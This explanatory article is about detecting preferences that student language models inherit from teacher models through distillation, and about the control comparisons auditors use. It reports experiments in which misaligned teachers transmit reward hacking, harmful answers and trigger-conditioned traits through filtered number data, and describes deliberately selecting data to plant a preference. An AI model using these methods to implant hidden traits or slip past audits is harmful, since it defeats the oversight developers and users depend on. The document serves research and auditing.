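# Detecting inherited preferences by comparing student and teacher models

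## What it means to inherit a preference, and what a comparison must include

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often use an existing model to help train a new one. The existing model is called the *teacher* and the new one the *student*, or a *successor* if both belong to the same product line. The *base model* of a student or teacher is the model before the training in question, and it may already be a finished chatbot.

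Developers usually use a teacher model for its skills, but the student may also inherit its preferences. A *preference* is a stable tendency to choose or favor some options over others. Researchers measure it by behavior, without claiming that the model experiences anything. A *trait* is any lasting tendency, including preferences, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and misalignment (behavior at odds with what the developers intend). To find a trait, researchers use *probes*, which are questions or tasks chosen to reveal it.

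### How one model shapes another

The most familiar way for a student model to inherit a preference is through its training data. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about research in *Nature*, describes *distillation* as training a student to mimic a teacher's outputs, often to get a cheaper model. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, throws out the bad ones, and adjusts the student's weights so that it is more likely to produce the teacher's wording. The student can inherit a preference even if the answers have nothing to do with it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave that name to a student's acquisition of a trait from data unrelated to it in meaning.

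A teacher can also act as a judge. In one common arrangement, a reward model, which scores answers, steers the student toward answers that score well. In another, the student sees pairs of answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen kind more probable relative to the rejected kind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a case from the open model Olmo 3. For 125,000 of its training pairs, the larger model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The rate at which the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected rose from 12% to 32% over the whole preference-training stage. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Training on them with the labels swapped, which made the small model's answers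 the chosen ones, gave 0.6%, so the student had picked up the difference between its two teachers.

A student can inherit a preference from a teacher's scores alone, without seeing any text the teacher wrote. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) had students write their own answers to knowledge questions, while a teacher only assigned probabilities to what they wrote. One teacher had learned to accept risks to people to meet an operational goal, and another had learned to avoid those risks. Granite-4.1-8B, a small IBM model, later avoided harm in 33.4% of test scenarios when the harm-accepting teacher had scored its answers, and in 42.5% when the harm-avoiding teacher had scored them.

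The most direct way for a student to inherit a preference is to start from the teacher's weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model from the Allen Institute for AI and three variants the institute built on it, one for long reasoning, one for ordinary chat and one for research on reinforcement learning. Each variant starts with whatever tendencies the base has and keeps them unless later training changes them.

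In commercial development, a preference can come from both a reward and reused model-written text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins that grew from GPT-5.1 onward. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many such words in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which model-written text containing the habit is reused as training data, but it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the reward from that of the reused text.

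Developers want to know a trait's source because the remedy depends on it. OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged references to goblins and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the references returned. Cloud and colleagues warn that a tendency to game rewards could pass to a student through reasoning text that looks harmless.

### Resemblance, descent and inheritance

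A teacher and a student may favour the same option for many reasons, so this resemblance doesn't show that either learned the preference from the other. Both may have been trained on the same web pages, or they may share a base model that already had the preference.

A model's *lineage* is the set of earlier models from which it descends, through weights or training data. A developer can document this lineage, but an outsider may have to infer it from a *fingerprint*, a measurable pattern in outputs or weights that marks the lineage. A model does not necessarily inherit any given trait from the models in its lineage. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports a test with a teacher instructed to write only in Spanish. In most training set-ups, the students then answered science questions in Spanish. In the one exception, the student practised on its own answers, the training objective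 penalised text to which the teacher assigned low probability, and the student learned from the teacher without adopting its language.

Tang and Yen found something similar with more ordinary traits. They trained two versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, one that avoided harm in 21% of scenarios and one that did so in 48%. Granite students trained on these two teachers' answers avoided harm in 30.3% and 30.7% of scenarios.

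A student model inherits a preference when the teacher's preference causes the student's. The student would then show the preference less, or not at all, if the teacher had lacked it and everything else about the training had stayed the same. A researcher can't observe the same student under both conditions, but can train a second one, the *control student*, in the same way on data from a teacher without the preference.

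### The four-model comparison

An invented example shows what each model contributes. A probe asks, in many wordings, whether to make a journey by train or by plane, and the researcher counts how often each model picks the train:

- teacher: 80%
- student: 50%
- base model of the student: 10%
- control student: 15%

It would be a mistake to credit the teacher with all 50 points of the student's rate, since the base model already picked the train 10% of the time. Subtracting that leaves 40 points, which is everything that changed during training, from whatever cause. The control student went through the same training without a train-loving teacher and still moved 5 points, perhaps because the new answer format favours the option that comes first. Subtracting those as well gives the estimate:

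(50 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 50 − 15 = 35 points.

So the inherited part is 35 points. The remaining 30-point gap between student and teacher measures how much they still differ and isn't evidence about cause.

The base model's 10% cancels out of this calculation, but it should still be measured because the same 35-point difference can arise in two ways. If the base model had been at 50% instead of 10%, the student would not have changed at all; ordinary training would have lowered the preference to 15%, and the teacher's data would have prevented that drop. The teacher's own rate isn't in the calculation either, but it shows that there was a preference to inherit and in which direction. If the teacher had picked the train 10% of the time, the researcher would have to look for some other difference between the two sets of training data.

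Tang and Yen's main experiment includes all four models and shows how misleading a comparison without the control can be. They used 22 short scenarios to train a harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B. On ManagerBench, where a model must choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of human harm, this teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of cases, compared with 50.6% for the unmodified Qwen3-32B. Both models then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers as training data. The students trained on the unmodified model's answers are the controls.

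| Share of scenarios in which the model avoids harm | Granite-4.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.1% | 14.0% | 35.3% |
| Control student | 44.7% | 25.1% | 45.6% |
| Student of the harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 18.9% | 31.0% |
| Student minus base, in points | +4 | +5 | −4 |
| Student minus control, in points | −17 | −6 | −15 |

Distilling the Granite student from the unmodified teacher raised its harm avoidance by about 20 points, and using the harm-accepting teacher instead cancelled most of that gain. Someone who compared the student only with its base model would see the small remaining gain and conclude that the harm-accepting teacher had made it slightly more careful. The same reversal occurs with Ministral-8B.

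The comparison then depends on how closely the control matches the teacher. In a pilot, Tang and Yen trained a teacher on statements about personality, each paired with a short agreement or disagreement, and its acceptance of harm under direct questioning rose by 26 points. In a second model, trained in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality, acceptance rose by 18 points, so about two thirds of the apparent trait came from the format. They redesigned the training and built a new format control on matters such as giving distances in metres, which left harm avoidance almost unchanged (48.6%).

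Their design leaves one gap. The control students learned from the unmodified Qwen3-32B rather than from this format control, so they do not rule out an effect of fine-tuning the teacher, regardless of what it was trained on. A third group of students mostly rules this out. Their teacher was harm-avoiding, with the same kind of fine-tuning toward the opposite choices, and they moved the other way (51.5% for Granite). *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also uses opposed teachers, which express different opinions.

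Students can also differ by chance. When Tang and Yen repeated the training of their Qwen2.5 and Granite students with new random seeds, which change the order of the data and some starting values, harm avoidance differed significantly in 5 of 12 comparisons between runs of the same student, by 4 to 9 points. The ranking of the two teachers' students never changed. Given this variation, the 5-point difference between base and control in the train example could be noise, but the 35-point difference could hardly be. The 6 points for Ministral-8B deserve some caution because they come from a single training run. Repeating the training doesn't help if the control's teacher also has the trait without anyone knowing, because the difference will then be near zero.

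### What an auditor can reach

Which of these comparisons an auditor can make depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (the whole system, including weights) and "outside-the-box" access (documentation, code, training data). For questions of inheritance, four levels matter:

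- With text only, an auditor can put probes to the teacher and the student, and to the base model if it is available. This can establish resemblance, and change since the base.
- Token probabilities make the same measurements finer. Telling a 1% preference from a 3% one by counting answers takes several hundred answers from each model, whereas the probabilities show the difference directly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) measures a preference for lions in this way, as the rise in the probability of "lion" over each student's matched control.
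- Weights let an auditor read a model's *activations*, the internal values that it computes while it reads or writes, and subtract one model's weights from another's if the two have the same architecture. An auditor can also train the model further.
- Training data show what the student learned from and, with good records, which model wrote it. Together with the base model's weights and the training recipe, they allow an auditor to replace the teacher's answers with those of another teacher and train a control student.

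Authors disagree about whether "white-box access" includes the training data, which an auditor needs to train a control student. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it. Casper and colleagues do not, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also treat information about the data as separate from access to the model. An auditor with "white-box access" may therefore be unable to train a control. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that stronger access brings an auditor closer to reproducing a system from scratch, and a control student is a partial reproduction with one ingredient changed.

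More access to a model does not by itself make a hidden trait easier to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models and tested whether an automated investigator could find them. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a helper model write varied openings for the target model to continue. That tool used only text, while tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but not others. These results are about finding a trait, and finding one in a student does not show where it came from.

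Training a control student can take little compute. Each of Tang and Yen's students took less than two hours on one graphics processor. But that repeats only the last stage of training, and a trait that entered earlier requires a much larger rerun. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million. They also released the data and checkpoints from every stage, so others can choose where to restart. Outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have that choice. According to Charnock and colleagues, they often get black-box access and little technical information, so the developer would have to train the control student.

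## The owl experiment: asking a student about a preference its teacher was given

The simplest way to find out whether a student has inherited a preference is to ask it. This requires knowing which preference to ask about, and Cloud and colleagues knew because they had given it to the teacher themselves. They published their experiments as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, and many later studies of subliminal learning copy their design.

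### How the experiment works

One chat model serves as the base model of both teacher and student. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers turn a copy of the model into the teacher with a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before any user's message. The prompt for owls begins "You love owls."
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and it replies with more numbers.
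3. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining requests and replies. This copy is the student, and it never sees the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reuses these questions and lists some of them, including "Name your favorite animal using only one word." Others ask which animal speaks to the model's soul, or which animal it would be if it could choose. Using several wordings is better than using one because the phrasing of a single question can favor a particular animal.

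According to Nature Asia, students of GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favorite, mentioned the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so the inherited part is at least 48 percentage points. Cloud and colleagues also questioned the original model, so the experiment includes all four models of the comparison.

The control teacher had no system prompt, so the comparison alone can't rule out that giving the teacher any emotional prompt would change the student's answers about animals. It would be odd, though, if such a general effect kept favoring the animal named in the teacher's prompt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* checked this in a small model, Pythia-160M, and found that the change mainly affected the target animal.

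Cloud and colleagues also searched the numbers for traces of the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably found it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues later traced the signal to a minority of "divergent" tokens, where the teacher and the student would write different numbers. Students that skipped those tokens in training did not acquire the preference.

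The order of the numbers can matter too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites a test by Cloud and colleagues in which shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal. But Pythia-160M students still acquired 40–92% of the original effect when researchers replaced every number with a random draw that matched only the teacher's number frequencies. With the same replacement, OLMo students of about a billion weights acquired only 5–36%.

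### Code, reasoning and misalignment

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other data and found that preferences also passed through code and through chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers a math problem.

The researchers then replaced the owl-loving teacher with a misaligned one. They trained students on its number sequences after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, they trained students on chains of thought, keeping only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while the control students did not.

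Nature Asia notes that favorite animals and trees are simple traits, and that the researchers wanted tests of more complex ones. Three of them have since helped to run some. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) added a fixed vector to a teacher's activations to make it cheat at chess. Its students saw only number sequences, but they tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the original model. This experiment has a stricter control than the owl experiment, because some control teachers had random vectors of the same strength added to their activations. No group of control students hacked in more than 7.3% of episodes.

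These chess students got more information from their teacher than the owl students did. At each position they were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, while the owl students saw only the numbers the teacher wrote.

### When teacher and student have different base models

A preference that passes between two copies of one model usually doesn't pass between different models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. Preferences did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

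Dubiński and colleagues ran a version of this test with a skill, counting the letters in a text. Training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%. The same kind of data did not help a student built on Nemotron, an Nvidia model, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so the model could learn the skill but did not pick it up from answers to unrelated instructions.

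Some newer experiments find transfer between different models, but it is much weaker. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same one million sequences of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

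*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* measured the gap across thousands of small students. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35.3 points. When the two models differed in initial random weights and the order of pretraining data, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

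A strong effect from meaningless data is therefore a hint that two models share a base. The hint is weaker if the data contain ordinary text, because a filter can miss faint references to the trait that a student with any base can learn from. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers by a teacher that favored Catholicism. Filters had supposedly removed every sign of this preference, but about one answer in two hundred still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence." When they applied a stricter filter to newly written answers, students trained on those answers named Catholicism about half as often in one training set-up, though this was a single run.

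### The theorem, and what it leaves open

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared base matters. It concerns gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

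For squared error, the core of the argument takes a few lines. Let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. On the inputs used for distillation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that shrinks this difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is a positive multiple of

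d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

and a square can't be negative. The same J appears twice because both models start from the same weights, a point on which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) builds its analysis. With different starting weights there would be two different matrices, and the overlap could be negative.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers the model writes depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a alone. The teacher's training raised a from 0 to 1 and left b at 0, so its sum is 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match the sum. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. The student is now halfway to the teacher's preference for owls, although it has never seen a question about them. Its b has risen too, unlike the teacher's, so a student can also pick up tendencies that its teacher lacks.

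The theorem does not guarantee a minimum effect size. If the numbers in the toy model depended on b alone, Jd would be zero and the student would learn nothing about owls. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from a prompt, without any change to its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the best-known result. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers a separate explanation for prompted teachers, in which the student learns an internal direction that has the effect of the prompt.

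The theorem also covers only a single training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which holds near the starting point that the student and teacher share and gives no guarantee once the teacher has moved far from that point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small network from the original study that classifies handwritten digits and has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

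Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the training steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When they removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. In this small network, a slight alignment over many steps was enough to transmit the trait. The same may not be true of language models, which are much larger.

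### When the questions miss the preference

A student can have an inherited preference and not show it when asked. Nief and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-7B, whose default system prompt identifies it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. They trained students on number sequences with that prompt in place, then asked them the usual 50 questions with the same prompt, with no system prompt, and with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. Each student was a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weight changes added to an otherwise frozen model. The table gives the share of answers that name the teacher's animal, at the adapter size that worked best for that animal.

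| Teacher's animal | Original model | Student, same prompt as in training | Student, no system prompt | Student, ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.3% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 71.9% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |

An auditor who left out the system prompt would have found no trace of the owl preference. The ChatGPT prompt probably favors wolves by itself, since wolf students trained without any system prompt named wolves 18.8% of the time under it. An auditor who compared the 19.9% under that prompt only with the original model's 8.9% could therefore mistake the prompt's effect for a leftover of the inherited preference. To tell the two apart, the base model and the control student have to answer under every prompt that the student does.

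Nief and colleagues also switched the adapter on and off at individual words. Activating it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while activating it everywhere else restored very little. The word had come to act as a trigger for the preference. Its position mattered less. When the researchers moved the introduction from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, owl answers rose from 21.4% to 52.4%. Students trained with an empty system prompt can also acquire a preference, and the formatting markers that surround every chat message seem to trigger it.

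A probe can miss a preference even with the right prompt if it counts answers too narrowly. Nief and colleagues searched answers for the animal's name, but wolf students often answered "wolverine." Feng and colleagues found that many students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal in one word, but mentioned their animal in response to everyday requests, such as one for a short story. They recommend asking both kinds of question. For a finer measure, they used the probability that a student completes "My favorite animal is the" with the target animal.

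Some traits appear only under a condition that no one would think to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained a female name, and 0.0% of the time when it contained a male name or no name. Asking more questions without female names would not have revealed the trait.

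### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from their results, which is that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In LoRA, each original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed and training adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α sets its scale. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and faded at high ranks. It vanished under full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. These results alone would suggest that a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

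Feng and colleagues traced the weak results at low rank to the learning rate (the size of each training step). The earlier comparison had used one rate for all ranks, and low ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the weak results disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With far more sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

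LoRA wasn't necessary for transfer in other experiments either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, which handles images as well as text, and found that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that preferred cats generated cats more often than the original model. With LoRA, the gain in the log-probability of the teacher's favorite fell only slightly, from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256.

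So "artifact" is too strong a word, but the objection is still partly right. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, which a developer would have no reason to do. When they instead chose the rate at which the student best predicted unseen numbers from the teacher, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences barely transferred at any rank. The training recipe can also explain some earlier failures. Cloud and colleagues had found that a liking for kangaroos did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues got it to transfer at rank 1, although a liking for leopards still did not transfer.

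The original GPT results can't settle the question because Cloud and colleagues trained those students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's method.

### A favorite animal without a teacher

A student that starts to like elephants after training on numbers did not necessarily have a teacher that liked them, so the owl experiment's inference from teacher to student does not hold in reverse. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, produced such a student without using a teacher.

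They took 19,990 requests to continue a list of numbers and filled in the replies with random numbers between 0 and 999. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on all of these examples. For each number in the replies, they estimated how far training on it would push that copy toward answering "elephant" instead of 16 other animals. Finally, they trained a fresh copy on the same lists, but did not train it to predict the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from "elephant".

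The original model named elephants 17% of the time, and the new one named them 80% of the time. Leaving out the numbers that pushed hardest toward elephants brought the rate close to zero, while leaving out numbers at random left it around 20%. The method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but barely changed it for polar bears. These figures are all averages over five training runs. Long and Paulo call their note preliminary and are unsure why the method works.

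The control student's numbers have to go through the same selection as the student's. A control trained on unselected numbers would name elephants at the ordinary rate, so the auditor here would see a gap of about 60 points and wrongly attribute it to a teacher that prefers elephants. If the same selection rule also gives the control an elephant preference, the gap shrinks and the auditor has reason to suspect the rule.

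Ordinary data cleaning is unlikely to do this by accident. Long and Paulo had to target elephants deliberately, and they needed scores from a model already trained on the random numbers. With scores from the original model, the rate of elephant answers rose only to about 25–28%. The most effective numbers also varied between models and between training runs that used the same recipe.

Deliberate selection also works on ordinary text. Feng and colleagues studied a method that uses existing pairs of better and worse answers. A model scores each pair by how much a system prompt about loving owls raises its preference for the better answer, and the student trains on the highest-scoring pairs. The scoring model counts as a teacher even though it may have written none of the text, in which case a record of who wrote the training data would not list it.

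### Preferences for an answer letter

Inherited tendencies can also distort the probe. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether a teacher's bias toward a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions passes to its students. The bias passed on in 7 of 8 models, with shifts from below 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

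A shift of 10 points could easily be mistaken for a preference about content. If the option about protecting people is always B, a student that has inherited a bias toward B will seem to favor protecting people more than it does. Rotating the options removes this error. A shift of 0.2 points is too small to matter for most purposes and very hard to confirm. With four options, an auditor who only counted answers would need several hundred thousand from each model to distinguish the shift from chance.

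One of the eight models, Phi-3-medium, had a clear internal representation of the letter bias, which the researchers could control by altering the model's activations. But the bias did not appear in the letters the model chose, so better questions would not have revealed it.

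## How the amount of training data changes which preference a test finds

A test can make it look as if a student's teacher loved lions when the teacher actually loved tigers. How often this happens depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the student trained on. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the owl experiment with data sets of different sizes and measured how much the student liked rival animals as well as the teacher's favorite.

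The main teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to have one favorite out of 16 animals or 16 plants. Each student had a control trained on equally many number sequences. The researchers then asked each student 60 questions, such as which animal it would choose for a poster, and recorded the probability it gave each of the 16 possible answers.

### The adjusted score and the margin

Dong and colleagues computed two numbers from these answers. The reference-adjusted score of an option is the student-minus-control difference from the four-model comparison, worked out for each option separately:

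adjusted score = score in the student − score in the control student

The localization margin compares the teacher's actual favorite, the target, with its closest rival:

margin = adjusted score of the target − largest adjusted score of any rival

In an invented example, the score is the share of a model's short stories that mention an animal. One story can mention both animals.

| | Control student | Student, little data | Student, more data |
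|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Lion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

With little data, tiger has an adjusted score of 0.25 and lion 0.30, so the margin is −0.05. An auditor who asked only about tigers would correctly find a gain. An auditor who didn't know the teacher's favorite would pick the option with the largest gain and report lions. With more data, the adjusted scores are 0.65 and 0.25, the margin is +0.40, and both auditors get the right answer. (The example uses one control student for both columns to keep it short. A real test needs a control for each amount of data.)

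In the real experiment, the margin was positive for 2 of 16 animals when students trained on 1,000 examples, and for 14 of 16 when they trained on 40,000. Plants needed more data, with the count rising from 2 of 16 at 10,000 examples to 11 of 16 at 100,000. A random guess would identify the exact favorite about once in 16 tries, so the test did hardly better than chance with the smallest data sets.

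The wrong answers were still informative. Students of teachers that preferred big cats tended to prefer lions. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the student preferred whales, and when the teacher preferred ravens or eagles, the student preferred owls. For several plants, the student instead preferred a common one, such as ferns or roses. An auditor with a small student should therefore read "lion" as "something like a lion". Even with the largest data sets, two animals and five plants had no positive margin.

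Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found the same confusion with longer lists. They used 30 cities, 30 animals or 30 colors, five open models and several kinds of training data, mostly with 10,000 examples per student. In 678 of 900 cases, at least one rival gained more than the teacher's favorite. In 508 of those, a rival from the favorite's own group, such as a color from the same family of hues, gained more. The favorite came first in the other 222 cases, about 25% of the total, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

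These counts aren't directly comparable with those of Dong and colleagues, because Zhao and Zhong measured gains relative to the base model rather than a control student. The baseline matters because a color's probability can shift in the same direction for almost every teacher's students. Early in one set of runs, blue, the base model's usual favorite, had lost probability in the students of 29 out of 30 teachers.

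### What a fixed list of rivals leaves out

A margin depends on which rivals are on the list. Dong and colleagues fixed their lists before training the students, using unmodified models' answers, so they could not drop a rival after seeing the results. But their animal list leaves out leopards, though it includes lions, tigers and cheetahs. If a teacher loved leopards, this test could only point to some other animal.

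The same gap can make a result that looks correct wrong. If leopard had an adjusted score of 0.70 in the student with more data above, adding it to the list would change the margin from +0.40 to −0.05. Adding options can lower a margin or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so a positive margin on a short list is weak evidence that the student has exactly the teacher's favorite. Dong and colleagues warn against reading their margin as a claim about every possible answer. If the auditor asks open questions before drawing up the list, the answers can add options that nobody had thought of.

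Some traits, such as giving dangerous advice, have no natural set of 16 alternatives, so for these Dong and colleagues report only how far the student differs from its control.

### More examples or more training

In the main experiment, students with more data also trained for longer. Each student went through its data ten times in batches of 16, so 1,000 examples took 625 training steps and 40,000 examples took 25,000. The extra steps alone might have sharpened the preference.

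To check this, Dong and colleagues trained every student for 18,750 steps and varied only the number of different examples. The last column shows how much higher the target's log-probability was than the other options'.

| Different examples | Passes through the data | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 60,000 | 5 | 7.4 |

So new examples matter even when the amount of training stays the same, though most of the gain came from the first doubling. The students' improvement at predicting the teacher's numbers rose much less, from 0.98 to 1.17 on the researchers' measure, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had little warning of the gain. Feng and colleagues also found that repeating a small data set did not have the same effect as adding examples.

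Longer training on the same data can even favor the wrong option. Zhao and Zhong tracked a student whose teacher preferred vermilion. By step 50, the probabilities of vermilion, red, scarlet and crimson had all risen about equally relative to the control student. By the end of training, at step 471, red was on average about 50,000 times as probable as in the control (from a very low base) and scarlet about 500 times, while vermilion was only 17% more probable. They did not test whether more examples would have restored vermilion's gain.

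Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, offer an explanation for why new examples help. They gave a teacher its preference by adding a known vector to its activations. They let the student learn only a vector of the same kind, so that they could measure how closely the two vectors matched. When the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a few hundred sequences were enough for an almost exact match. When it was trained only on the tokens the teacher had written, the match remained much less close, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

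The small data set therefore held enough information about the preference. The trouble was noise, since each written token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. Let λ measure how strongly one direction of the vector affects the numbers, and let N be the number of tokens. In the approximation that Chen and colleagues use, the noise in the training signal along that direction has a variance of about λ/N. As training goes on, it in effect divides the signal by λ to recover the vector, and this changes the variance of the error to

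(λ/N) / λ² = 1/(λN).

If λ is 100 times smaller, the student needs 100 times as many tokens to learn that direction equally well. Training on the same tokens again doesn't help, because N is the number of independent draws.

This might explain why students learn "big cat" before "tiger", if the difference between tigers and lions lies in directions that barely affect the numbers. Chen and colleagues did not test that. The explanation also can't apply unchanged to the main experiment of Dong and colleagues, because their teacher always wrote its most probable token, which left no random draws to average out.

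### Why a clean pilot doesn't clear the full run

A developer who tests a student trained on a small sample of a teacher's data may miss an unwanted preference that would appear after training on the full data set. This would have happened in one variant of Dong and colleagues' experiments, in which the student wrote its own number sequences and the teacher only assigned probabilities to them. With 10,000 examples, the target's lead over the other options was slightly smaller than in the control, by 0.15 for animals and 0.35 for plants. With 80,000 examples, the lead was larger than in the control, by 2.15 for animals and 2.30 for plants.

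A pilot can also detect a trait but badly underestimate its strength. Dong and colleagues gave one teacher a prompt that called it evil and told it to steer users toward harm, and gave a control teacher a benevolent prompt. The students were again trained only on numbers. They then answered 300 open questions in at most ten words each. Three language models judged the answers, and so did five people who didn't know which student had written them.

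| Share of answers judged unsafe | Control | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges | 2.0% | 10.7% | 23.0% | 33.7% |
| Human judges | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.3% | 38.0% |

In this case, a pilot with 10,000 examples would have detected the change, but only if it included enough questions. When asked about its political beliefs, the student claimed to have none after training on 10,000 or 20,000 examples, but supported authoritarianism after 40,000. A test that only measured refusals would also have missed the change, because the students remained about as likely as before to begin with a refusal on a standard set of harmful requests.

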